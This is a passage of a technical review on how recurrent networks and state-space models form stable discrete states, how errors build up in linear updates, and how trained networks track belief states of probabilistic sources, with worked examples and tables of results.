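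Setting the input to zero was a reasonable way to find the sentiment networks' fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results with the average of all the word vectors, which is almost zero. For a sine wave generator, Sussillo and Barak had to include the actual input, because its fixed points don't exist without that input. This network of 200 units receives a constant number that specifies one of 51 frequencies. Each input has its own fixed point, with two unstable directions, in the middle of the path that the hidden state traces. The hidden state circles this point at a distance without coming to rest there, at a rate that the eigenvalues predict well.

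On most tasks the input changes at every step, so a different map updates the network's state each time. The attractors of each map alone are not enough to predict what happens when the maps alternate. A direct test has to perturb the state while the network continues processing input.

### Displacing the hidden state

In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks with 20 tanh units. The networks learned nine regular languages, including parity and the Tomita languages, as well as addition in bases 2 and 4. Two additions to the training affect how to interpret the results. At each step, every unit received Gaussian noise, usually with a standard deviation of 1, multiplied by the unit's own previous activation, so a unit that is off receives no noise. Training also penalised the absolute size of the weights,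 which tends to switch off units that the network does not need.

To give reliable answers under this kind of noise, the network has to push its active units to the flat ends of the tanh curve, near −1 and +1. A unit with a total input of 0.5 has an activation of 0.46, and adding noise of ±1 to the input moves it to 0.91 or −0.46. With a total input of 3, the activation is 0.995, and the same noise moves it only to 0.999 or 0.964. A typical unit in a network trained without noise used the whole range from −1 to +1, while a typical unit in a network trained with noise stayed at the two extremes.

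For Tomita language 3, only four of the 20 units were active, and the hidden states formed eight compact clusters. Minimising these gave the correct five states. A network that added numbers in base 4 had six active units and 14 clusters. Only one of its units fed back into the recurrent layer. It presumably stored the carry, which is the only information addition needs to keep from one digit to the next.

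Oliva and Lago-Fernández then started the network in each of its clusters, added Gaussian noise to the hidden state and fed it every possible string of five symbols. They repeated this with displacements of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Within a few steps, the hidden states had gathered at the centres of the clusters where they would have been without the noise. They recovered even when the noise pushed some units below −1 or above +1, values the units cannot reach by themselves.

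Recovery alone would not show that a network remembers anything, because the unit tanh(0.1h + u) recovers from every displacement by forgetting its earlier state. These networks also passed memory tests. Trained on strings of at most 100 symbols, they made no errors on strings of a million symbols, both on Tomita language 3 and on a language that requires remembering the first symbol throughout. A standard LSTM began to fail at about 300,000 symbols on the first language and much earlier on the second. The networks that passed both tests therefore had separate regions that correct errors while preserving the distinctions the task needs.

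The displacements were small compared with the gaps between clusters. Two clusters whose active units are at −1 or +1 differ by about 2 in at least one unit, which is ten times the largest displacement. A large enough push would move the network into the wrong cluster, but the experiment does not show how large.

The noise in training is a more serious limitation. The displacement test covered only networks trained with it, so these results show that RNNs can learn stable discrete states, but not that they usually do. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network formed its eight attractors without such noise, but its task required it to hold each bit for an unpredictable time.

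## How states merge in training, and behaviour on longer strings

Ordinary gradient training can also produce discrete states without added noise, depending on the amount of data and the size of the initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, tracked this process in a network learning parity by extracting an automaton after every pass through the training data.

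### From a tree of strings to a finite automaton

The network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, which output 0 for a negative total input and pass a positive one on unchanged. It learned from every binary string of up to 10 symbols, about 2,000 in all.

At first the weights are so small that most strings lead to almost the same hidden state, and the extracted automaton has few states and random outputs. Training then moves the hidden states apart until the automaton is a complete tree with one state per string. At this point the network has memorised its training data, and the tree does not determine what the network should do after an eleventh symbol.

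Around the time the training error reaches zero, states begin to merge. Once enough of them have merged, every transition leads back to an existing state and the automaton is finite. The error on longer strings, which had barely changed until then, falls at all lengths at once. It went to zero even on strings of 10,000 symbols, a thousand times the training length. Blair and Pollack had earlier observed a similarly sudden drop in the number of states.

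The extracted automaton depends on which hidden states count as the same. Van Rossem and Saxe treat two as one state if they are closer together than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. Even a difference this small could matter later. If the network doubled a 1% difference at every step, it would exceed the standard deviation after seven more symbols, and the strings that produced the two hidden states might then get different answers. The automaton therefore describes the network's long-run behaviour only if the updates keep small differences small. The correct answers at 10,000 symbols suggest that they do, although van Rossem and Saxe report no test in which they displaced the hidden state.

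States would also seem to merge if all the hidden states moved close enough together that the distances between them fell below a fixed cutoff. The mean distance between hidden states never fell during training, so this can't be the full explanation.

### Why merging lowers the error

A network can fit the training strings just as well without merging states, by forming a tree with a separate state for each history (the string read so far). Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the mergers to continuity, meaning that nearby hidden states give similar outputs. Suppose two histories need the same output and the network already gets one of them right. Moving the other history's hidden state towards the first one's then improves its output.

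Let d be the distance between the two hidden states and s the slope of the output between them, so that the two outputs differ by sd. If the targets are the same, training has to bring sd to zero. It can shrink d, which merges the states, or shrink s, which makes the output insensitive to the difference between them.

Gradient descent on the error ½(sd)², where s is the slope and d is the distance between the two states, changes d at the rate −s²d and s at the rate −d²s. This means s² and d² fall at the same rate, so s² − d² stays constant and the smaller of s and d goes to zero. The states merge if d starts at 0.1 and s at 0.5, but if those values are swapped, the slope goes to zero and the states stay 0.49 apart.

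The full model uses vectors for the hidden states and includes all N continuations that follow both histories in the training data. It assumes that training can adjust the two hidden states and the output for each continuation freely, and that the outputs are roughly linear near the pair. The squared distance then ends at

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B)

A = d₀² − kN s₀²

B = kN × (mean squared difference between the two histories' targets)

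Here d₀ is the initial distance, s₀² is the initial squared slope averaged over the continuations, and k is the learning rate of the hidden states relative to that of the outputs. If the two histories need different outputs after any continuation, B is positive and the states stay apart. If the histories need the same output after every continuation, B is zero, and the states merge when A is negative.

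The initial weights largely determine the sign of A. Suppose each update at the start of training shrinks distances by an average factor G, which is below 1 when the weights are small. Van Rossem and Saxe then estimate that two agreeing histories merge if

N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ > C

where m is the length of the shorter history, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. For the parity data n is 0, because every history is also a training string in its own right. More data, smaller initial weights and longer histories all make a merger more likely.

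Longer histories also have a disadvantage, because the training strings stop at 10 symbols and each extra symbol in a history roughly halves N. They have a net advantage only if G is below about ½. By a rough calculation, the initial weights in this experiment shrink differences more than tenfold per update, which easily meets that requirement. Long histories therefore start close together because of the same contraction that makes untrained networks form clusters, and training then separates the pairs that disagree.

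In this model, agreeing pairs approach each other from the start, so it cannot explain why the network first builds a tree. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore also analysed a version in which the two hidden states can drift at different speeds. A history of ten symbols passes through the recurrent weights ten times, so a change in those weights affects its hidden state more than it affects the hidden state of a two-symbol history. The longer history's hidden state moves faster, and the pair separates before it merges. In the trained network, pairs that differed more in length did separate at first more often. Agreeing pairs that first separated and later merged accounted for the whole drop in the number of states.

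### Redundant states and a sharp boundary

All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged agreed on all future outputs. For parity, this is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because two histories with different parities need different outputs immediately, so a network without training errors could hardly give them the same hidden state. The large number of agreeing pairs that merged is more informative, because the network could have fit the training data without merging them.

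Many other agreeing pairs never merged. Pairs merged only if the shorter history had reached a minimum length, as the condition predicts. Some pairs stayed apart even beyond that length, possibly because they never came close enough to affect each other. As a result, the final automaton had far more than two states, and a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity machine. Redundant states are therefore a normal result of successful training.

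Redundant states also weaken a guarantee that van Rossem and Saxe give. They argue that a finite automaton which fits the data must be correct on all strings if the data include every string no longer than the number of states in the task's automaton. The standard result, however, guarantees that two automata are equivalent if they agree on all strings shorter than their combined number of states. For parity, training on all strings of up to 10 symbols therefore gives this guarantee only for learned automata with at most nine states. A larger automaton could fit all the training strings and still give wrong outputs on longer ones, so the evidence that this network handles longer strings correctly comes from testing it on them.

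Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the number of training strings and the scale of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training data. With too little data or too large initial weights, the networks kept the tree and scored 50% on strings of 100 symbols, no better than guessing. With more data and smaller initial weights, accuracy jumped to 100%, and the boundary between the two outcomes was sharp. The same architecture can therefore reach zero error on the same training set with or without forming a finite automaton.

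The pattern also appears in tasks other than parity and in networks without ReLU units. Van Rossem and Saxe trained networks on randomly generated automata with up to seven states and found qualitatively similar results. On parity, networks with tanh units also behaved similarly, and so did networks with a sudden jump in the output function, although their training was noisier. For the random automata, Van Rossem and Saxe show one example in detail and give no statistics across tasks, so it is unclear how often training fails on harder tasks.

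They describe the theory as simple and not necessarily a realistic model of all the learning. It considers only pairs of nearby hidden states and leaves out interactions across the whole hidden-state space and the effects of particular architectures, regularisation and noise. They also caution that an automaton may not fully describe a network when the data are more complex or continuous.

### Distinct states without error correction

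Linear recurrent networks have no squashing function in their update:

h′ = A(x)h + b(x)

The matrix A and the vector b can depend on the input x but not on the old hidden state h. State-space models such as Mamba belong to this family. They have become popular for language modelling because two such updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form, so a computer can combine the updates for different parts of a text in parallel. A tanh network has to compute its updates one at a time.

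A linear network can compute parity as the earlier unit h′ = sh does, by multiplying its hidden state by −1 at each 1 and by 1 at each 0. This gives it two distinct hidden states but no error correction.

Training also has to find the factor −1 precisely. With a learned factor of −0.99, the signal falls to 0.37 after 100 ones and to 0.00004 after 1,000. The sign is still correct in exact arithmetic, but at that size an output threshold that is off by 0.001 would give every string the same answer. With −1.01, the signal grows to about 2.7 after 100 ones and 21,000 after 1,000. The tanh memory unit avoids this problem because its attractors set the size of the stored value.

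In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks of this kind learn to track states from text alone. They generated transcripts of Python sessions in which commands shuffle five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the current order. The network only had to predict the next token. Five variables have 120 possible orders, so the matching automaton has 120 states.

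Their main network was DeltaNet, whose update multiplies the hidden state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where the input determines the number β and the unit vector k. This scales the part of the hidden state along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. At β = 2 the factor is −1, so the network can swap two stored values. If k points along (1, −1), the update turns (a, b) into (b, a). The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so the factor is never negative. Grazzi and colleagues had shown in 2025 that letting β reach 2 makes parity and permutations possible.

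Siems and colleagues trained models on sessions of up to 64 commands with at most eight commands between reveals, then tested them with longer sessions and rarer reveals. DeltaNet with the extended range learned the task and extrapolated well in all five training runs. The original version and a transformer did not. Each DeltaNet layer runs several updates in parallel, called heads. In the trained network, one head in layer 12 consistently set β to about 2. Restricting that head to nonnegative factors made the predictions much worse, while restricting any other head in that layer had no effect.

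This is good evidence that the network tracks the order of the variables by reflections, but weaker evidence of how long the hidden state would stay accurate on its own. A linear network can overwrite a stored value with one just printed in its input, so the print statements in the test sessions may also have removed accumulated errors.

Overwriting is not always enough when the commands themselves are uncertain. Siems and colleagues describe a program that swaps the second and third of three variables with probability ½, then prints the second, which turns out not to have moved. An ideal observer concludes that the third has not moved either. Reaching this conclusion from stored probabilities requires dividing by the total probability that remains, which a linear update cannot do. In their linear representation, the entry for the third variable halves each round, falling below 10⁻³⁰ after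 100 rounds. This is a worked construction, not a measurement on a trained network, but it shows why linear networks that track known swaps may struggle with uncertain ones.

### How errors build up

The lack of error correction is a general property of linear updates, as Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. Take a string that returns every automaton state to itself, such as 11 for parity, and let F be the network's combined update for that string. If the hidden states p and q represent two different automaton states, an exact network has F(p) = p and F(q) = q. For a linear network F(h) = Ah + b, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

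A(p − q) = p − q

So F preserves differences along the line from p to q, including errors that could turn one state into the other. A curved map such as tanh(2h) can shrink these errors near the two stored values, because it is nearly flat there and steep in between.

Chung and colleagues trained a range of networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and tested them on strings of 100 to 1,000. The tasks were parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three shuffled items, which has six states. The table gives the longest tested length at which accuracy was still at least 90%, first for one layer and then for two. A dash means the network did not learn the task even at the training lengths.

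| Network | Update | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | linear | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | linear | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Negative Mamba | linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | linear | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
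| tanh RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Negative Mamba is a version of Mamba that allows negative factors. The two gated RNNs multiply each unit by a number between 0 and 1. In the token-gated network this number depends only on the input, so the update stays linear in h, while in the state-gated network it also depends on h. The figures are the best results from a search over settings and three random seeds, so they show what each design can reach, not what a typical training run gives. Chung and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Terzic and colleagues in which variants of state-space models fitted regular languages at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer strings.

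Some recurrent networks fail on tasks that their design could in principle solve. AUSSM, a linear model, can represent counting modulo any number because it rotates its hidden state. But when counting modulo 6, it handled strings of only up to 200 symbols with one layer and 100 with two.

Chung and colleagues tested how the networks handle errors by adding noise to the hidden state at the twentieth symbol and comparing the result with an undisturbed run on the same input. The difference between the runs shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps in the two nonlinear networks. It also shrank in the Mamba variants, but only because their updates shrink everything, including the stored information. In the token-gated RNN, the difference grew by orders of magnitude.

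They also measured how the clusters change as strings get longer. For each length, they applied the output weights to the hidden states, then divided the average distance between a state and the centre of its own cluster by the smallest distance between two centres. When this ratio is below ½, a state at the average distance is still closest to its own centre. In the nonlinear networks, the ratio stayed below ½ at every length. In Negative Mamba and the token-gated RNN, it started low and rose, so clusters that are distinct on short strings can overlap on long ones.

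A steady drift makes the time of failure roughly predictable. If the centres are 1 apart and the error grows by 0.001 per step in a constant direction, the ratio reaches ½ after 500 steps. Across the trained networks that crossed this threshold on the three-item task, the crossing point correlated with the length at which accuracy failed (r = 0.87 on logarithmic scales). Accuracy failed somewhat later than the threshold suggests, when the ratio was close to 1.

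A nonlinear function helps a network correct errors when it shrinks them around each stored state without also shrinking the differences between the states, but nonlinearity alone is not enough. Chung and colleagues changed only the function that a simple recurrent network applies after each update. The network tracked the three items for 1,000 symbols with tanh, ReLU and three other functions that act on single units or small groups, but it failed with functions that only rescale the whole hidden state to a standard size.

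### What success and failure on long strings imply

A network with discrete states can still fail on long strings, because it may have learned a stable automaton for the wrong language, as one of Blair and Pollack's networks seems to have done. The pattern of errors is more informative than failure alone. If the network has only memorised a tree, accuracy drops to chance soon after the training length. If small errors are accumulating, accuracy declines at a greater length, determined by the rate of drift. If the network has learned the wrong automaton, its errors have little to do with length.

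Success on long strings limits how fast errors can grow. If a network is still right after 10,000 symbols, any steady drift must have covered less than half the gap between its states, or under 0.005% of the gap per symbol. The network can meet this limit by correcting its errors or by making extremely small ones, and its answers alone do not distinguish the two. Errors do less harm on parity, because a network that multiplies by −1 also flips the sign of any earlier error, so errors from different steps partly cancel. This probably helps explain why so many linear networks in the table reach 1,000 symbols on parity but not on the other tasks. Yet the two-layer token-gated RNN also tracked three items for 1,000 symbols, although its linear updates cannot correct errors. In the one-layer version, the gaps between clusters grew along with the errors.

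Negative Mamba's results are a clearer warning. Each unit in this type of network updates independently, multiplying its old value by one number and adding another. Nowak and colleagues show that in floating-point arithmetic such a unit can alternate between two values but never cycle through three. Multiplying by a positive number preserves the order of the values and multiplying by a negative number reverses it, and rounding does not change this. An update that permutes a finite set of values must therefore leave each one in place if it preserves their order, or return each one to its place after two applications if it reverses their order.

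Stacked layers can count modulo 4, 8 and other powers of two, but not modulo 3 or 6. For the same reason, they cannot solve the three-item task. Unsigned integers do not remove this limit. A corollary in the article's appendix rules out counters in that arithmetic for every number that is not a power of two, although the abstract claims them for every even number. By this result, no setting of Negative Mamba's weights could solve either of the harder tasks at all lengths. With two layers, it still stayed above 90% accuracy on both up to 200 symbols, more than three times the training length.

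The content of the test strings matters as well as their length. In a random binary string of 10,000 symbols, the longest run of a single symbol is usually about 13. Such strings would almost never reveal the slowest drifts that Tiňo and colleagues found, which took dozens of repetitions of one symbol to cause an error. Long runs of each symbol, or of short patterns, are a harder test because the same small errors can add up without interruption.

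## Networks trained to predict a probabilistic source

Unlike with parity or a Tomita language, an observer of a random source usually can't be certain of its current state. A network that predicts the next symbol as well as possible therefore has to track the probability of each state, as in the two-state example at the start.

### Updating a belief

Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a symbol and then switches state with probability 0.1. It emits 0 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and otherwise emits 1. An ideal observer knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols. Let b be the probability the observer assigns to A just before the next symbol. The probability of B is then 1 − b, so b specifies the whole belief state.

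The observer first uses Bayes' rule to find p, the probability that the source was in A when it emitted the symbol:

after a 0: p = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

after a 1: p = 0.2b / (0.2b + 0.8(1 − b))

The source may then have switched, so the belief for the next step is

b′ = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

Starting from b = 0.5, the symbols 0, 0, 1 give these values:

| Symbol | b before it | p | b for the next step | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
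|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.644 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| 1 | 0.835 | 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.528 |

The last column is 0.2 + 0.6b, using the new b. For a source with any number of hidden states, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, give an update that amounts to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where η is the row of probabilities for the hidden states. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a source in one given state emits x and moves to another given state. In the example, T⁽⁰⁾ has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). It takes (0.5, 0.5) to (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum gives (0.74, 0.26), as before.

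A predictor with only two states, "probably A" and "probably B", cannot always make the better guess. The belief favours A after both 0 and 00. If a 1 follows, b falls to 0.433 in the first case but only to 0.547 in the second, so the better guess for the next symbol is 1 after 01 and 0 after 001. The set of beliefs above ½ therefore fails the region condition, because a 1 moves some of them below ½ and leaves others above it.

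Adding more states does not make the predictor exact. A run of 0s raises the belief to 0.74, 0.835, 0.862, 0.869, 0.871 and so on towards 0.872, which it never reaches, and each value gives a different probability for the next symbol. After a 0 that follows a long run of 1s, the belief is only about 0.397. In general, the belief lies between 0.397 and 0.872 after a 0, and between 0.128 and 0.603 after a 1. These ranges overlap, and strings can produce beliefs arbitrarily close to any number from 0.128 to 0.872.

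### Predictive states and unifilar sources

Two histories belong to the same predictive state if every possible future has the same probability after both. The states of a minimal automaton are defined the same way, but with outputs instead of probabilities. Computational mechanics, the field that studies predictive states, calls them causal states and calls the machine they form the ε-machine of the source. In the worked example, each distinct belief is a separate predictive state.

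Whether the number of predictive states is finite depends largely on whether the source is unifilar, meaning that its current state and the emitted symbol together determine its next state. The source in the worked example is not unifilar, because when it emits 0 in state A, it may stay in A or move to B. *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2010) describes two sources, each with two hidden states, that illustrate this difference.

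The Even Process is unifilar, meaning that its current state and the next symbol together determine its next state. In the first state, it either emits 0 and stays there or emits 1 and moves to the second state. In the second state, it always emits 1 and returns to the first. Every block of 1s between two 0s therefore has even length. After seeing a 0, an observer knows that the source is in the first state and can follow its state exactly from then on.

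The SNS Process always emits 1 in its first state, and then either stays or moves to the second. In the second state it either emits 1 and stays, or emits 0 and returns to the first. Here too the state is certain after a 0, but the next 1 makes it uncertain again. If every choice has probability ½, the probability of being in the second state after a 0 followed by n 1s is n/(n + 1). The table uses ½ for the choices in both sources.

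| 1s since the last 0 | Even Process: probability of a 0 next | SNS Process: probability of a 0 next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

For the Even Process, a predictor needs only the parity of the 1s since the last 0. This is the earlier parity memory with a reset, so two thick regions of hidden states are enough. The predictor needs two more beliefs before the first 0, but the chance of no 0 in 20 symbols is only about 0.1%. For the SNS Process, the predictor needs the number of 1s since the last 0, and this number has no upper limit.

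An observer of some unifilar sources can never be certain of their state. If someone alternates between tossing two coins with different biases, an observer who does not know which coin came first can become ever more confident about which is next, but never certain. The observer's belief can therefore take infinitely many values, which cluster around certainty in one coin or the other. Travers and Crutchfield note that for every finite ε-machine, the observer's uncertainty shrinks towards zero on almost every sequence.

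Sources that are not unifilar normally have infinitely many predictive states. Jurgens and Crutchfield trace this to work by David Blackwell in the 1950s, and describe the predictive models of HMMs as generically infinite. In one of their two-state examples, the beliefs form a Cantor set, what remains of an interval after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. According to *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010), the set of predictive states can be discrete, fractal or continuous.

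The difficulty arises in predicting the symbols, not in generating them, because a machine can generate symbols with the right statistics by running the two-state source.

### A continuum and its finite approximations

One tanh unit can follow the belief in the worked example closely. Let s be +1 for the symbol 0 and −1 for the symbol 1, and take

h′ = tanh(0.95h + 0.693s), with 0.5 + 0.4h as the estimate of b

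Starting from h = 0, the symbols 0, 0, 1 give estimates of 0.740, 0.841 and 0.546. On other strings the estimate stays within about 0.04 of the ideal belief. The earlier memory unit had the same form but a weight of 2 on h, which gave it two attractors and let it store a bit. With a weight of 0.95, each input symbol has only one attracting fixed point, and the hidden state moves between these points as the symbols change.

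A search for fixed points would find these two, at estimates of about 0.87 and 0.13. They are the beliefs that follow a long run of one symbol, though they could easily be mistaken for the source's hidden states A and B.

Clusters can be misleading in the same way. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) gives the example of an alarm whose rate depends on a hidden regime. The regime switches with probability 0.2, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 in one regime and 0.1 in the other. The belief in the high-alarm regime then lies between 0.63 and 0.78 after an alarm and between 0.22 and 0.37 after a silence. Each range splits again according to the symbol before, and this splitting continues without end. A network that tracked this belief perfectly could show two clean clusters, and extraction would return a two-state automaton whose transitions never conflict.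 But the automaton's state records only the last symbol, while the ideal probability of another alarm ranges from 0.60 to 0.73 within the cluster that follows an alarm.

A finite machine can still come close to the ideal predictor. In the worked example, each update shrinks the difference between two beliefs, measured in log-odds, ln(b/(1 − b)), by at least a fifth, so rounding errors fade instead of building up. If the observer rounds the log-odds to the nearest 0.1 after every symbol, 39 states are enough, and the predicted probability of a 0 is never off by more than 0.04. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 takes about 380 states and makes this bound ten times smaller.

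Feng and Meng prove a general version. If all of an HMM's transition probabilities are positive, an observer with on the order of log(1/ε) bits of memory can estimate the log-probability of any future event to within ε, however far ahead the event is. If the source has two distinguishable states and every symbol is possible in both, no observer can do this with a lower order of memory.

For a source like the worked example, the correct solution is a continuous belief, which any machine with finitely many states can only approximate. The reverse holds for a regular language, where the correct solution is a discrete machine and a network's continuous dynamics may only approximate it. Noise and finite precision limit how many belief values a real network can distinguish, but that limit depends on the network's precision, so the source does not determine a correct number of states for researchers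 to look for.

### Belief geometry in trained networks

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested whether ordinary training produces this solution. They trained simple tanh RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs, each with four layers of 64 units, to predict the next symbol of four sources, and trained transformers for comparison. They used linear regression to recover ideal beliefs from the networks' activations, a method that Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) had applied to a transformer in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

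| Source | Symbols | Finite generator | What an ideal predictor tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | HMM with three states | probabilities of the three states |
| Bloch Walk | 4 | one quantum bit | a point in a disc |
| FRDN | 2 | quantum system with three levels | number of b's since the last a |
| Moon | 3 | linear model with three dimensions | a running total since the last a |

Mess3 is a three-state source similar to the worked example. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol matching the resulting state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075. An observer's possible beliefs about the state form a fractal inside a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

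No finite HMM can generate the other three sources. "Quantum" in the table refers only to a compact description of how the predictions change. The data are ordinary strings, and the networks run on ordinary computers. In the Bloch Walk, the belief starts at the centre of the disc, and the first symbol moves it about 27% of the way to the edge in one of four directions. A 1 immediately after a 0 reverses the 0's effect on the belief.

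The matrices for FRDN and the Moon Process reduce to simple rules. In FRDN, each a resets the belief to the same point, and each b then rotates part of it by 2,000 radians, equivalent to about 112°. An ideal predictor of the Moon Process is an integrator with a reset. It keeps a total that returns to zero on each a, rises by 1 on each b and falls by about 0.69 on each c.

After training, Riechers and colleagues recorded the 256 activations across all four layers for every string of up to eight symbols. They then fitted a single linear map, with a constant term, from these activations to the ideal belief, giving likelier strings more weight. One measure of the fit was the root mean square distance between the fitted and ideal beliefs. For another, they took every pair of strings and compared the cosine similarity between the two ideal beliefs with that between the two fitted ones. For the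 LSTM on Mess3, the Bloch Walk and the Moon Process, the two sets of similarities agreed almost perfectly, with R² between 0.99 and 1.00.

Untrained networks were one important control, because even random weights can make hidden states cluster by recent symbols, and recent symbols largely determine a belief when the influence of older ones fades. The untrained networks gave clearly worse fits than the trained ones. On the Bloch Walk, the LSTM's error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 of 20,000 training epochs.

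The second control was a classical approximation that predicts each symbol from the previous three. For the Bloch Walk it has 64 states, the same as the number of units in one layer. The activations of the LSTM and the transformer fitted the approximation's beliefs much worse than they fitted the ideal ones. In the comparison of angles, R² for the approximation was between 0.36 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and the Moon Process. Riechers and colleagues report that, by the distance measure, the ideal beliefs fitted best for all three recurrent designs on all four sources.

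The classical control rules out only one discrete alternative. After three symbols, the approximation's state is known with certainty, so the regression has to find a separate direction in the activations for every three-symbol ending. The poor fit shows that the networks do not store recent symbols this way. A network with a fine grid of discrete states near the ideal beliefs would have passed the test almost as well as one with a true continuum of states.

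Short strings also limit the evidence for a continuum. In FRDN, strings of up to eight symbols produce at most 16 distinct beliefs, eight for strings that contain an a and eight for strings of only b's. In the Moon Process, they produce at most 80. A finite automaton could track all of these beliefs exactly. Mess3 and the Bloch Walk, with 9,840 and 87,380 possible strings, are better tests of graded hidden states. Riechers and colleagues also used a single random seed throughout, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs.

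### What good prediction already implies

In the worked example, the formula b = (P(0) − 0.2)/0.6 recovers the belief from an ideal prediction, so any network that predicts this source perfectly contains the belief, whatever its internal design. The same is true of Mess3, the Bloch Walk and the Moon Process, where a linear formula turns the probabilities of the next symbol into the belief. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used regression to recover beliefs from six language models prompted with symbols from 40 HMMs. They point out that no linear probe can separate the belief from the next-symbol probabilities in Mess3.

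Good prediction does not automatically produce a linear fit, because a network's last layer is linear in the logarithms of the probabilities rather than in the probabilities. But in the Bloch Walk each probability stays between 0.18 and 0.32, where the logarithm is close to a straight line, so the good fit there shows little beyond the fact that the network predicts well.

The regression is more informative when different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only about later ones. Among the four sources, this is possible only in FRDN, which has two symbols, so a single probability describes the next-symbol prediction, while the belief has three dimensions. The regression still recovered the ideal belief well from the trained recurrent networks. It was flexible, with 257 coefficients for each dimension and at most 510 strings, but it was equally flexible for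 the untrained networks, where the fit was worse. Shai and colleagues had found something similar in a transformer trained on a source with 36 beliefs. Distances between beliefs in its activations matched the ideal distances (R² = 0.95) far better than distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31).

Accurate predictions are stronger evidence than the regression about whether the network's states are discrete or continuous. A network computes its output from its hidden state, so a network that gives hundreds of different probabilities must have at least hundreds of hidden states, and one with only a handful could not predict Mess3 accurately.

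This argument holds only for networks that predict nearly as well as possible, and not all do. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023), in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed*, trained LSTMs with 110 units on 100 random unifilar sources with roughly 240 states each. The networks guessed the next symbol wrongly about 50% more often than an ideal predictor, whose error rate on such sources is typically about one in four. An observer who knows the current state of a unifilar source can track it perfectly from then on with finitely many states, but the trained networks did not reach an equally good solution.

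Networks can also learn to encode beliefs without being trained to predict symbols. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) describes networks trained by reinforcement learning to act while observing only part of their environment. Their hidden states carried a lot of information about the ideal belief, although less when random actions made the histories noisier.

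None of these measurements shows that a network uses the belief. A unit could follow b exactly but have no influence on the output, because its outgoing weights are zero, while other units make the prediction. The regression would still find the belief in that unit. To test whether the prediction depends on the belief, a researcher has to change the belief inside the network and see whether the output changes as Bayes' rule requires.

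## Networks trained to generate the output of a hidden Markov model

Generating a random source's symbols is easier than predicting them, because the network can use its own state instead of inferring the source's state. Two regions of hidden states, with some noise to move the network between them, would be enough to generate the output of a two-state source.

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks on this task in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. HMMs can divide an animal's natural behaviour into a few discrete modes with random switches between them, and the researchers wanted to know how a network with continuous activity could produce such switches. The trained networks did not seem to switch by moving between stable fixed points, one for each state of the HMM. The earlier memory unit, tanh(2h + u), would switch that way if u were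 random noise. It would stay near one of its two attractors until an unusually large value of u carried it across 0.

### Training on batches of sequences

The networks were simple RNNs with ReLU units:

h′ = ReLU(Wh + Ux)

y = Ah

At each step the input x is a new vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The vector y contains a score, or logit, for each of three output symbols. The network converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a symbol at random. This symbol does not go back into the network, so x is the only source of randomness in the hidden state.

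A network trained to generate an HMM's output has no single correct output at any step, because even two runs of the same HMM produce different sequences. Torre and colleagues therefore compared whole batches of sequences, rather than comparing each output with a correct one as in ordinary training. Suppose the HMM produced AAAA and BBBB, while the network produced BBBB and AAAA. If the sequences are compared in that order, every symbol is wrong, but if each generated sequence is paired with the closest target, the total distance is zero.

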